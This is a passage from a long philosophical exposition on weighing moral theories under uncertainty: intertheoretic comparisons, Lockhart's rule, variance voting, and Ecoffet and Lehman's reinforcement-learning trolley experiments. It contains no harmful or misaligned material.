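MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show at most that we can't compare some theories. Other comparisons seem obvious, especially between views that differ on only one issue. For example, killing animals is a much more serious wrong if they have rights as humans do than if they don't.

Such comparisons can even give us rough numbers. Singer argues that failing to give a large part of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues use an estimate that charities can save a child's life for about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to keep that sum even if spending it gave a drowning child only a one in ten chance of rescue. If so, saving a child for certain matters at least ten times as much as keeping the money, and someone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's view should give.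 MacAskill and colleagues are less sure about a one in a hundred chance, so a credence below 0.01 may not be enough.

Two theories can also differ only in whose welfare counts. Suppose two utilitarians agree about every choice that affects only humans, but one of them also counts animals. Saving a human life seems to be worth the same on both theories, because both utilitarians value human welfare for the same reasons. Their rankings don't establish this, since we could double every number on the humans-only theory without changing its ranking. If reasons are part of a moral theory, the theory is more than a ranking of prospects.

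We also compare people's convictions. Laura used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now she thinks it is outrageous. James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong, while Jane thinks it is an abomination. If these people care about each wrong in proportion to how serious they think it is, we can compare their convictions through the strength of their preferences. This argument won't persuade economists who deny that we can compare preference strength between people, and MacAskill and colleagues assume that we can.

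A sceptic could say that remarks like these are only about rank. Perhaps James ranks extramarital sex between jaywalking and lying, and Jane ranks it between lying and murder. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rank alone can't explain why Sophie should avoid chicken even if she thinks eating it is probably slightly better. Her reason is that eating it would be much worse if chickens had rights. But this won't persuade someone like Gracely, who thinks she should act on the most likely theory and so doesn't accept that she has this reason.

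People who find Sophie's caution sensible have reason to reject the third premise of the arbitrary unit argument, because the premise would rule out the easy comparisons as well as the hard ones, but they still have to say what fixes the unit.

MacAskill and colleagues think that a moral theory should have more influence when more is at stake on it. They therefore accept that total utilitarianism will swamp a theory on which only people who already exist count. There were about 7 billion such people, and they expect at least tens of trillions in the future. Even a one in ten chance that humans last as long as a typical mammal species would add 10 to 20 trillion. A possible disaster can dominate a decision in the same way. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive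 calculations, this possibility would have outweighed everything else in the decision to go ahead, but nobody would conclude from this that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seems.

The analogy works against someone who accepts a comparison and objects only to the advice that follows from it. But we judge the destruction of the planet and the benefits of the test by a single set of values, so we already know that one is far larger. Hedden's factor of 12 billion depends on equating a unit of total happiness with a unit of average happiness, and neither theory gives us a reason to do that. With the other unit, the factor was 2. Total utilitarianism still dominates when the population is enormous, but this is less surprising, because a total utilitarian thinks more is at stake when there are more lives. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that some of the worry about swamping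 is about letting tiny probabilities of huge stakes decide what we do, which is also a problem when we are unsure only about facts.

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes both swamping and the difficulty of comparing theories to how we assign values to options. We ask how much we would desire an option if a certain theory were true, then try to combine the answers for different theories.

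### Agreement about ratios

If two theories agree about something, that agreement might give them a common unit. In 2006 the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that he doesn't explain what it is for theories to share a difference. Andrew Sepielli proposed a test in 2009: if two theories give the same ratio of differences among three options, the differences are also the same size on both. In symbols, if

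(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B))/(CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)) = (CW₂(A) − CW₂(B))/(CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)),

then CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(A) − CW₂(B).

MacAskill and colleagues show that this test leads to a contradiction. Annie and Betty are the same age, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. We can treat both, treat only Annie or treat neither. On utilitarianism and on prioritarianism, treating the second person adds exactly as much as treating the first, so the ratio is 1 on both theories. According to the test, saving one of them is therefore worth the same amount on both. If we measure well-being in years lived and use the square root for prioritarianism, we get a different exchange rate for each age:

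| Age of Annie and Betty | Utilitarian gain from saving one | Prioritarian gain from saving one | Utilitarian units in one prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | about 17 |

The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and so gets 18 for the older pair. With or without the rounding, one prioritarian unit can't equal both 9 utilitarian units and about twice that many.

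The test fails because ratios of differences don't depend on the unit. Both theories treat Annie and Betty equally, and would still do so if we multiplied every prioritarian number by a million. Sepielli later gave up the proposal because of this objection.

He also suggested using the gap between two particular acts, such as listening to music and killing for fun, to define a unit of choice-worthiness, much as a metal cylinder near Paris once defined the kilogram. But an egoist, who thinks that each of us should pursue only our own good, will see a very different gap between these acts than a utilitarian will. MacAskill and colleagues show that even a cup of tea won't work as a standard. The pleasure of drinking it adds the same value on total utilitarianism however many people exist, but on average utilitarianism it adds less value the more people there are.

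### Agreement about what is good

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks instead for goods that both theories value for the same reasons. He imagines Clara, who is certain that the right act is always the one with the best results. She is also certain that pleasure is good in itself, but unsure whether beauty is. Since she has no doubts about the value of pleasure, she can use a unit of pleasure as the unit for both theories. The theory that values beauty tells her how much beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, and we can call that amount a unit of beauty. If *p* is her credence that only pleasure is good, the expected value of an option is

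pleasure + (1 − *p*) × beauty.

If *p* is 0.6, an option with 7 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty has an expected value of 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11, so it is better than an option with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty.

Tarsney uses this to answer Hudson, who thought the woman in his example couldn't compare pleasure with self-realisation because she is sure that one of them is worthless, so no fact could make an exchange rate between them correct. Tarsney replies that the rate doesn't have to come from the true theory. Clara's comes from a theory she thinks may be true, and she can use it because it is rational to maximise expected value. She can even compare a theory on which only pleasure is good with one on which only knowledge is good, if she has some credence in a third theory on which both are good. But this doesn't help the woman in Hudson's example, because her credences of 0.6 and 0.4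 add up to 1, which leaves none for a theory on which both pleasure and self-realisation are good.

Sometimes a person's theories give exchange rates that don't fit together. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who divides their credence equally among three theories:

- Pleasure and knowledge are good, and a unit of one is worth a unit of the other.
- Knowledge and beauty are good, and a unit of one is worth a unit of the other.
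- Beauty and pleasure are good, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

Suppose someone has some credence in each of three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that counts it, then a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Yet having these credences doesn't seem irrational.

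In his dissertation, Tarsney avoids the contradiction by saying that a good has the same value on two theories only if other things are equal. On this view, someone whose rates don't fit together is irrational unless they have some belief that explains why, for example, pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because sceptics deny that anyone needs beliefs about how values compare across theories. They also think an account of intertheoretic comparisons should explain why the comparisons hold, and not only show that scepticism is unjustified, just as a reply to a sceptic about the external world should explain how we know we have hands.

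Tarsney can reply that he isn't offering a general account. He admits he assumes that pleasure is worth the same on both of Clara's theories, and describes a case in which it might not be. Clara might accept the pleasure-only theory only if moral facts are independent of our attitudes, and accept the other only if morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. But he needs only one person without such doubts. The sceptic has to tell this person that she can't treat pleasure as equally valuable whether or not beauty is also good. That is hard to believe unless we already think a theory is just a ranking.

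If Clara can compare her theories, the difficulty of comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics is no reason to ignore moral risks altogether. Tarsney points out that some people think patriotic and family obligations are incomparable, but nobody concludes that investors should stop maximising their expected returns. This answers the claim that we can never weigh one moral theory against another, but it doesn't explain what makes the value of pleasure on one theory equal to its value on another, as MacAskill and colleagues asked.

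### How far agreement extends

The reasons behind a theory sometimes settle a comparison that its ranking leaves open. Tarsney imagines Simone, who is undecided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below a certain level of well-being. She might think they deserve double weight because deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes. In that case, the better off count the same on both theories and the worse off count twice as much on the second. Or she might think people who already have enough can't demand that others care about them equally. Then the worse off count the same on both theories and the better off count half as much on the second.

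If Simone has no further reason for the double weight, Tarsney suggests that the worse off should count at least as much as they do on utilitarianism, and at most twice as much. These limits can settle most choices. Suppose she is equally confident in the two theories and can help one person below the level or one above it. If the worse off count *r* times as much on the second theory as on utilitarianism, the better off count *r*/2 times as much. Averaged over both theories, a benefit to the worse-off person counts

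(1 + *r*)/(1 + *r*/2)

times as much as an equal benefit to the better-off person. This is about 1.33 if *r* is 1, and 1.5 if *r* is 2. Simone should therefore help the worse-off person if the other would gain less than 1.33 times as much, and help the better-off person if they would gain more than 1.5 times as much. Only the cases in between are undecided.

We can't set similar limits for prioritarians who value well-being by its square root. The weight they give to a person's gains grows without limit as that person's well-being approaches zero and shrinks toward zero as it rises, so there is no highest or lowest weight to compare with the utilitarian's. Whatever exchange rate we choose, the two theories will give equal weight to people at some level of well-being.

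Shared principles can also help people who don't add up values. Tarsney's example is David, who thinks some kinds of killing are absolutely wrong. He also thinks he must not do anything that is more likely than not to be one of them. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but he doesn't know whether Thomas is an innocent threat or whether killing innocent threats is absolutely wrong. If he gives each possibility a probability of 60% and they are independent, the chance that killing Thomas is absolutely wrong is 36%, so he is permitted to do it. Tarsney suggests that we weigh risks this way within groups of similar theories. Where we can't compare the groups, we could use another method, such as following the most likely one.

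The philosopher Jennifer Carr has proposed that we divide our credence among hypotheses about how choice-worthy each option is, all in the same unit, instead of among moral theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, asks how anyone could be justified in using the same unit for all of these hypotheses. He imagines a man who is unsure whether to eat fish because he can't decide between Singer's theory and that of W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties. Even if each philosopher had written down a function to maximise, the man would have no reason to think they had used the same unit.

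Inti, another of Aboodi's characters, has conflicting intuitions about eating fish. Animal suffering seems negligible to her, but she suspects that this is a prejudice against other species. If it is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and leaving it at −1, with 0 for a neutral choice. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she values eating the fish at −6 in the same unit, while leaving it stays at −1 because it would be just as frustrating. She thinks the two assumptions are equally likely, so eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and leaving it −1.

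Aboodi thinks Inti's comparison is justified because she builds both hypotheses from her own evidence and uses one unit throughout. He suggests that Tarsney's approach should also depend on the person's evidence, not just on whether two theories have a good in common. A sceptic could object that we might multiply both values on the second assumption by 0.3. Eating the fish would then have an expected value of −0.4 and leaving it −0.65, so she should eat it. Inti can answer that this would make missing her lunch less bad on the second assumption than on the first, although all her evidence suggests that it is equally bad on both. The man who can't decide between Ross and Singer has no similar value that he can hold fixed across the two theories.

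## Rescaling theories by the spread of their values

Someone undecided between Ross's and Singer's moral theories may have numbers for each theory and still lack a common unit. A structural rule creates one by rescaling the theories so that some feature of their scores, such as the gap between the highest and the lowest, is the same size in each. The rule uses only the scores, not what the options are or why a theory favours them, so it doesn't need facts about absolute amounts of choice-worthiness or a good that both theories value.

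### Equal ranges and equal variances

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that we treat the best available options on each theory as equally right, and do the same for the worst. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to range voting, in which each voter gives every candidate a score from, say, 0 to 10. To apply the rule, we can divide each theory's scores by their range, the highest score minus the lowest.

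MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) devotes a chapter to an alternative called variance voting. The variance of a theory's scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which gives them a variance of 1, and then chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted average. Engineers do the same arithmetic when they standardise each reward separately. If a theory scores all the options equally, neither rule rescales it, since it can't affect the choice.

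Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. The credences are equal, so we can simply add the rescaled scores:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total after dividing by the range | Total after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 2 + 0.53 = 2.53 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2.67 = 2.67 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 1.07 = 1.07 |
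| D | 10 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Theory 1's scores have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, while theory 2's have a range of 100 and a standard deviation of about 37.4. Every option scores at one extreme or the other under theory 1, so its standard deviation is half its range, compared with only 37% for theory 2. Variance voting therefore gives theory 2 more weight than Lockhart's rule does, and the result is B instead of A. Multiplying all of theory 2's scores by 1,000 would change neither rule's result.

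### Why equal say might favour one rule

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen objected to proposals to use the equal-range rule to compare people's utilities. He pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of that person's utilities at 1. Lockhart expected critics to call his rule ad hoc, and defended it as a "principle of fair competition among moral theories", like counting every vote equally in an election. Andrew Sepielli later objected that it is still arbitrary to equalise the best and worst options rather than, say, the best and the average.

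MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli that we can't be unfair to a theory in the way we can to a person. But they think fairness makes sense as a demand for neutrality when there is no fact about how two theories' stakes compare. Without neutrality, an arbitrary choice of unit can let one theory dominate another, as with average and total utilitarianism. They want a rule that gives theories "equal say", meaning that a theory's influence over a wide variety of decisions should depend only on our credence in it.

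They argue that Lockhart's rule fails this test when we apply it across all possible decisions. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a version of utilitarianism with limits. On the utilitarian theory, the best anyone can do is save 10 billion lives, and the worst is force 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save this person's family of four. If the absolutist theory has only two levels, right and wrong, then one lie covers its whole range. If a life of agony is as bad as saving a life is good, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives, and saving the family covers only one five-billionth of it. The rule therefore forbids the lie unless the person's credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

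Rules that equalise the gap between the average and the best or worst option have a different fault, which is that they can favour one of two theories that are mirror images. Suppose that on one theory nine options score 10 and one scores 0, and on another nine score 0 and one scores 10. It seems that these theories should have equal influence. But the best option is 1 above the average on the first theory and 9 above it on the second. Making these gaps equal multiplies every difference on the first theory by nine, relative to the second. Equalising the gap between the average and the worst option has the opposite effect. The standard deviation is 3 on both theories, so variance voting gives them equal influence.

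### Distance from indifference

A theory on which all options are equally choice-worthy has no effect on any decision. The further a theory's scores are from equal, the more influence it has. We can make this precise by treating the scores as coordinates. With two options, each theory is a point on a plane, and the theories that score both options equally form a diagonal line.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three theories, whose scores for the two options are (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). The nearest points on the line are (−1.5, −1.5), (3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.5), because the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the average score. The distances are about 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. In general, for *n* options with scores *x*₁ to *xₙ* and an average of *m*, the distance is

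√((*x*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*xₙ* − *m*)²),

which is √*n* times the standard deviation. Since *n* is the same for every theory, putting all the theories at the same distance from indifference means giving them the same standard deviation, and so the same variance.

This argument depends on how we measure distance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider two other measures. If we add up the scores' distances from a common value without squaring them, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the median score, and we should equalise the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest distance, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the score halfway between the best and worst, and we should equalise the range, which is Lockhart's rule. They prefer straight-line distance because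 it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously the right measure. The argument excludes the rules that use the average, but it doesn't establish variance voting on its own.

### The influence of a little more credence

Their other argument is based on voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election if we know nothing about how the others will vote. Here the vote is a small increase in our credence in a theory. Suppose that the theory favors one of two options by *d*. The increase changes our choice only if the other theories nearly cancel out, leaving the option that this theory disfavors ahead by less than the small amount that the increase adds to its rival. That amount is proportional to *d*, so the probability that the increase changes our choice is also roughly proportional to *d*.

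If equal say means an equal probability of deciding the choice, we should therefore make the average difference between two options the same for every theory. But a theory's influence also seems to depend on how much is at stake in the choices it decides. Under utilitarianism, deciding whether a million people die matters far more than deciding whether to prick someone with a pin. The probability of deciding a choice is proportional to *d*, and the gain from deciding it is *d*, so the expected gain is proportional to *d*². The average of *d*² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so giving every theory the same expected gain means giving them all the same variance.

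Comparing two theories' gains seems circular, because we need a common unit to say that the gains are equal, and a common unit is what we are looking for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the circularity by requiring that we measure the gains on the scale we use to make the choice. They prove that only variance voting then gives theories equal influence.

This is the better of the two arguments because it explains why differences should be squared, but it still relies on complete uncertainty about the other theories. A person who knows which theories they find plausible can often tell that slightly more credence in one of them would change nothing. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an account by someone who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, concludes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

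### Splitting an option

Variance voting seems to depend on how we count options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories start with the same variance:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have an average of 10 and a variance of 54. Now suppose we notice that there are two morally equivalent ways of doing D, such as pushing a switch left or right. If we list them as separate options, the variance becomes 59.2 for theory 1 and 66.2 for theory 2, so we have to shrink theory 2's scores relative to theory 1's.

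Listing an option twice can change what we should do. Suppose our credences are 0.39 in theory 1 and 0.61 in theory 2. With four options, D beats A by 13.42 to 13.12. With five options, we divide the scores by the new standard deviations, 7.69 and 8.14, and A beats both versions of D by 1.66 to 1.65. Lockhart's rule doesn't have this problem, because listing an option twice doesn't change the highest or lowest score.

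MacAskill and colleagues reply that we need a measure, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If A, B, C and D each have a size of 1/4, the two versions of D share its 1/4. When we weight each score by the option's size, the variances stay at 54 however finely we divide D. A measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. With a measure, some theories with no best or worst option also have a variance, provided that extreme scores are rare enough. Lockhart's rule can't rescale such a theory, because the theory's range is infinite.

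But we still have to choose a measure. If D has a size of 2/5 and the others 1/5 each, the variances are 59.2 and 66.2 again, whether or not we split D. People who disagree about whether D deserves one share or two will use different exchange rates between the theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest basing the measure on a person's most basic prior beliefs about which options they might face. These don't change as the person learns more, so the exchange rate stays fixed. But two people with the same credences in the same theories could still have different priors and reach different verdicts.

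In the case of the murderer at the door, whether the person should lie can depend on the standard deviation of utilitarianism, which nobody knows. Suppose half of all options, by size, are absolutely wrong on the absolutist theory. Its standard deviation is then half its range, so avoiding the lie is worth 2 standard deviations, or 0.02 after multiplying by the 1% credence in that theory. If the standard deviation of utilitarianism is 100 lives, saving a family of four is worth 0.04 × 0.99, or about 0.04, so the person should lie. If it is 1,000 lives, saving the family is worth only about 0.004, so the person shouldn't lie.

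### One decision or all of them

We could avoid this uncertainty by measuring the spread only over the options someone actually faces. MacAskill and colleagues call this the narrow version of the rule and tentatively prefer it, partly because people can apply it. The broad version measures the spread over all possible options, and we can hardly tell where a particular act falls among those.

The narrow version makes the comparison between two options depend on what else is available. In the table at the start, variance voting chose B. If we remove C, the standard deviations become 4.71 and 43.2, and A wins with 2.58 to B's 2.31. The winner changes even though B is at least as good as C on both theories. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that other ways of rescaling theories share this weakness. Any method that respects the theories' unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory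 dictate will violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The narrow version can also lead to cyclic choices. When there are only two options, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. Suppose we give equal credence to three theories, which rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In pairwise choices, the rule then favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every narrow rule of this kind produces such cycles, and they prefer the broad version, although two of them also wrote the book that favours the narrow one.

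The book argues that cycles may be harmless. People worry that someone with cyclical choices would pay again and again to exchange one option for another, but MacAskill and colleagues cite recent work arguing that this needn't happen. In elections, dependence on other candidates encourages voters to lie about their preferences, but this problem doesn't arise with theories because their rankings can't be strategic.

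A more serious problem is that the narrow version doesn't reflect how much is at stake. One decision can have higher stakes than another on the same theory, even though MacAskill and colleagues are right to reply that stakes can't be compared across incomparable theories. On utilitarianism, a lie that saves a million lives is far more important than a lie that spares someone a pinprick. If lying and telling the truth are the only options in each case, the narrow version makes the utilitarian gain from lying equally large in both. It discards the information about size that an interval scale provides, which was supposed to be the reason for using variance voting instead of a rule for rankings.

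Tarsney found another problem, which arises when we are also unsure about facts. MacAskill and colleagues report his example, in which theory 2's scores depend on the state of the world:

| Hypothesis | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 4/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 in state 1 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 in state 2 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Averaging theory 2's scores over the two states gives 8, 10 and 12. Rescaling then stretches these small differences until they are as large as theory 1's. Theory 2 has more credence, at 5/9, so C wins. If we then learn that state 1 is impossible, theory 1's credence rises to 4/7 and A wins. A goes from worst to best because we ruled out a hypothesis on which it was the best option.

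MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest rescaling theory 2 before averaging over the states. Its scores in each state already have the same spread as theory 1's, so the expected values are 13.3 for A and 6.7 for C before we learn anything, and 11.4 and 8.6 after we rule out state 1. A scores higher both times, and its score falls after we rule out state 1, as it should. The drawback is that we have to average over the facts in the same way for every theory, including theories that recommend more caution about risk.

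### Whether structural rules report real comparisons

Someone who uses a structural rule might be claiming that an equal share of each theory's spread really is an equal amount of choice-worthiness. Or they might think there is no fact about how theories compare, and want a fair procedure for choosing anyway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that we might also accept that more is at stake on one theory and still limit its influence, as we might limit the influence of one person with enormously strong preferences on a group's decision.

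The claim about real comparisons would answer the argument that every theory's unit is arbitrary, because we could compare any two theories that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without knowing anything more about them. MacAskill and colleagues reject the claim because it rules out beliefs that seem reasonable.

In one of their examples, two utilitarian theories differ only on whether animals count. On the second theory, an animal's life is worth half as much as a human's. This table combines the natural comparison with the one that Lockhart's rule requires:

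| World | Humans only, natural | Animals too, natural | Humans only, equal ranges | Animals too, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |

On the natural comparison, the humans are worth 100 on both theories, and someone who comes to believe that animals count will think the world contains more value than before. On Lockhart's rule, this person must think that humans are worth only a fifth as much as they had thought. If we equalise the variances instead, the 100 humans are worth about 22 on the second theory, which is hardly better. Structural rules use only the scores, so they can't take into account that humans have value for the same reasons on both theories.

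People can also lose their moral beliefs gradually. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who reads nihilist books and decides first that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness is worthless. Intuitively, he thinks less and less is at stake. Suppose he started by valuing a great work of art at 90, his own happiness at 10 and doing nothing at 0. When he stops valuing art, the range falls from 90 to 10. Lockhart's rule stretches it back to 90, so his happiness counts nine times as much as it did. Under the rule, the total at stake stays the same until he stops valuing his own happiness, when it drops to zero.

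Beliefs about one theory can also connect two others. Tarsney suggests that a theory on which two goods matter can set an exchange rate between them. Abel, for example, isn't sure whether only pleasure is good, only achievement is good, or both are. But he is sure that if both are good, the pleasure from option A is worth 100 and the achievement from option B is worth 200. He therefore thinks that B has twice as much value on the achievement theory as A has on the pleasure theory. Lockhart's rule sets both of these values at 100, so it implies that Abel is irrational to apply his exchange rate to the other two theories.

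Beth, by contrast, is certain that if pleasure and achievement are both good, no amount of one could equal any amount of the other. She concludes that a theory on which only pleasure is good can't be compared with one on which only achievement is good. But both theories give interval scales, so a structural rule compares them precisely. A defender could say that the rule applies only to theories that are comparable. They would then need another way to tell which theories are comparable, based on more than the scores.

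MacAskill and colleagues add a fifth objection, that structural rules don't allow one theory to be an amplified version of another, identical except that every difference in value is larger by the same factor.

The first three examples don't count against variance voting as a fair procedure, because MacAskill and colleagues use it only where theories are incomparable. If we can compare the two utilitarian theories, we should put them on their natural scale and rescale both by the same number before weighing them against an incomparable theory, so that the humans are still worth the same on both. We can also preserve the comparisons among Meursault's successive beliefs and among Abel's three theories. Beth can use the procedure too, since it doesn't imply that a unit of pleasure really equals any amount of achievement.

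But this defence requires us to know which theories are comparable. Someone who wrongly treats the two utilitarian theories as incomparable will shrink the value of human life for no reason. The proposal to limit a theory's influence is more vulnerable to the objections, because it overrides comparisons that we accept. Someone who adopts it must explain why a theory should have less influence than its stakes and our credence in it would give it.

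### Trolley problems on a grid

Philosophers had mostly discussed single choices, but a machine makes many small ones, and each affects what it can do next. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested variance voting on sequences of choices like these. They trained programs on small grids that represent versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless someone intervenes. In the simplest version, the program can move onto a switch to divert the trolley towards one bystander. The utilitarian score is −1 for switching and −*X* for doing nothing. The deontological score, which here counts only harms the program causes, is −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing.

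For each theory *i*, their program learns *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), the total choice-worthiness it can expect on that theory if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues with the compromise policy. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ *Cᵢ* × (*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − μ*ᵢ*(*s*))/σ*ᵢ*,

where *Cᵢ* is the credence in the theory and μ*ᵢ*(*s*) is the average of *Qᵢ* over the actions available in that situation. To find σ*ᵢ*, they calculate the variance over actions in each situation, average it over the situations the program encounters, and take the square root. This is closer to the broad version than the narrow one.

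Averaging over situations lets the stakes affect the decision. If the only choice is between switching and doing nothing, and *X* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The program should then switch to save ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%, but to save two people only if it is above about 84%. Ecoffet and Lehman also found in training that switching became more common as *X* increased. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 did not change the outcome under variance voting, but it did when they simply added the raw scores.

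They compared this with their own method, Nash voting, in which a separate program represents each theory. The programs vote for or against every action, and each has an equal budget to spend on votes. The action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Each program learns to vote in the way that gets the best results for its own theory. The aim is an equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own votes.

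Nash voting ignored the stakes in the simple trolley problem. Both programs spent everything on the only decision they faced, so the theory with more credence won whether *X* was 2 or 10. When each episode contained two trolley problems, the programs saved some of their budget if the first was unimportant, and the stakes began to matter. It also failed to compromise in a version with three options:

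| Theory | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Let it hit *X* people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on both theories when *X* is large. Variance voting chose it when the credences were similar, but Nash voting, apart from minor glitches, always either pushed the man or did nothing. Nash voting sometimes compromised when the programs weren't given information during training about which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it otherwise didn't. Training was also often unstable.

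Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple problem. The action scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so neither theory would recommend it, but it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than the spread of the deontological ones. If *X* is 10 and the credences are equal, utilitarianism's lead in the simplified calculation is about 3.5 without the extra action, against deontology's 2, so the program switches. With the extra action, the leads are about 0.06 and 0.22, so the program does nothing. Nash voting was unaffected. We could delete any action that is worst on every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that we would have to restore the doomsday action if some theory with a tiny credence favoured it.

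Sequences of choices raise further problems. In one version, the program has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. A common training method assumes that each theory will choose the next action, so utilitarianism's vote for the lie is too strong. The program then lies but doesn't push the man, which is pointless on utilitarianism and wrong on deontology. Learning from the actions that the compromise policy actually takes prevents this. Ecoffet and Lehman construct another case, in which variance voting never settles on one of two routes. The spread of each theory's values depends on which situations the program visits, and taking either route produces spreads that favour the other.

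Ecoffet and Lehman show that variance voting can be a restricted form of Nash voting. Suppose that each program must vote in proportion to its theory's real values, that a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size, and that the sequence of situations is fixed. A program that uses its whole budget then has to divide the values by their standard deviation. This result depends on squaring, as the argument from distance does. If a vote used up budget equal to its size instead, the program would divide the values by their average distance from the median. They used this simpler rule in their main Nash voting experiments because the squared rule was less stable.

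These experiments are demonstrations more than measurements. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, and where training was unstable they chose the result that seemed closest to an equilibrium. Ichihara et al. and Liu et al. have since used similar arithmetic to balance the rewards of language models, and could check whether translations read better or answers were correct more often. Ecoffet and Lehman had no such test of whether their program weighed utilitarianism and deontology correctly, and relied on judgements about particular cases, such as that a program should save ten people more readily than two.

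## Theories that differ only in how much is at stake

Structural rules such as variance voting cannot distinguish a theory from its amplified version, because the two have the same scores after rescaling. This is a fault only if amplified theories are possible, as MacAskill and colleagues believe.

Their definition of an amplified theory has two parts. Theories 1 and 2 have the same interval-scale structure if there is a constant *c* and a positive constant *k* such that, for every option A,

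CW₂(A) = *k* × CW₁(A) + *c*.

Theory 2 amplifies theory 1 if they have the same structure and the gap between any two options is larger on theory 2. For example, both theories might hold that the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B, but both gaps are twice as large on theory 2.

The equation alone doesn't show that more is at stake in theory 2. If theory 1 scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5, the scores 0, 2 and 10 might come from an amplified theory or from theory 1 expressed in a smaller unit. Doubled numbers in a list of masses could likewise mean heavier objects or a smaller unit. We can infer amplification from *k* only if both sets of scores are already on a common scale. In that case, theory 2 amplifies theory 1 when *k* is greater than 1, whatever *c* is.

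### Two ways to become impartial

The main example in *Moral Uncertainty* is about a utilitarian called Sophie. At first, she thinks that everyone's welfare has value, and that her relationships with her family and friends give their welfare extra value. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare is equally valuable. She could explain this in two ways.

Perhaps relationships never add value. MacAskill and colleagues call this view Benthamite utilitarianism, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Or perhaps Sophie has a morally valuable relationship with everyone, of the kind she thought she had only with family and friends. They call this kinship utilitarianism. If she used to think that a benefit to her brother was worth ten times the same benefit to a stranger, the views compare like this:

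| View | Benefit to her brother | Same benefit to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie's original view | 10 | 1 |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship utilitarianism | 10 | 10 |

Someone certain of the first utilitarian theory would make exactly the same choices as someone certain of the second. But if Sophie accepts the first, she thinks her brother matters less than she used to believe, and if she accepts the second, she thinks strangers matter more.

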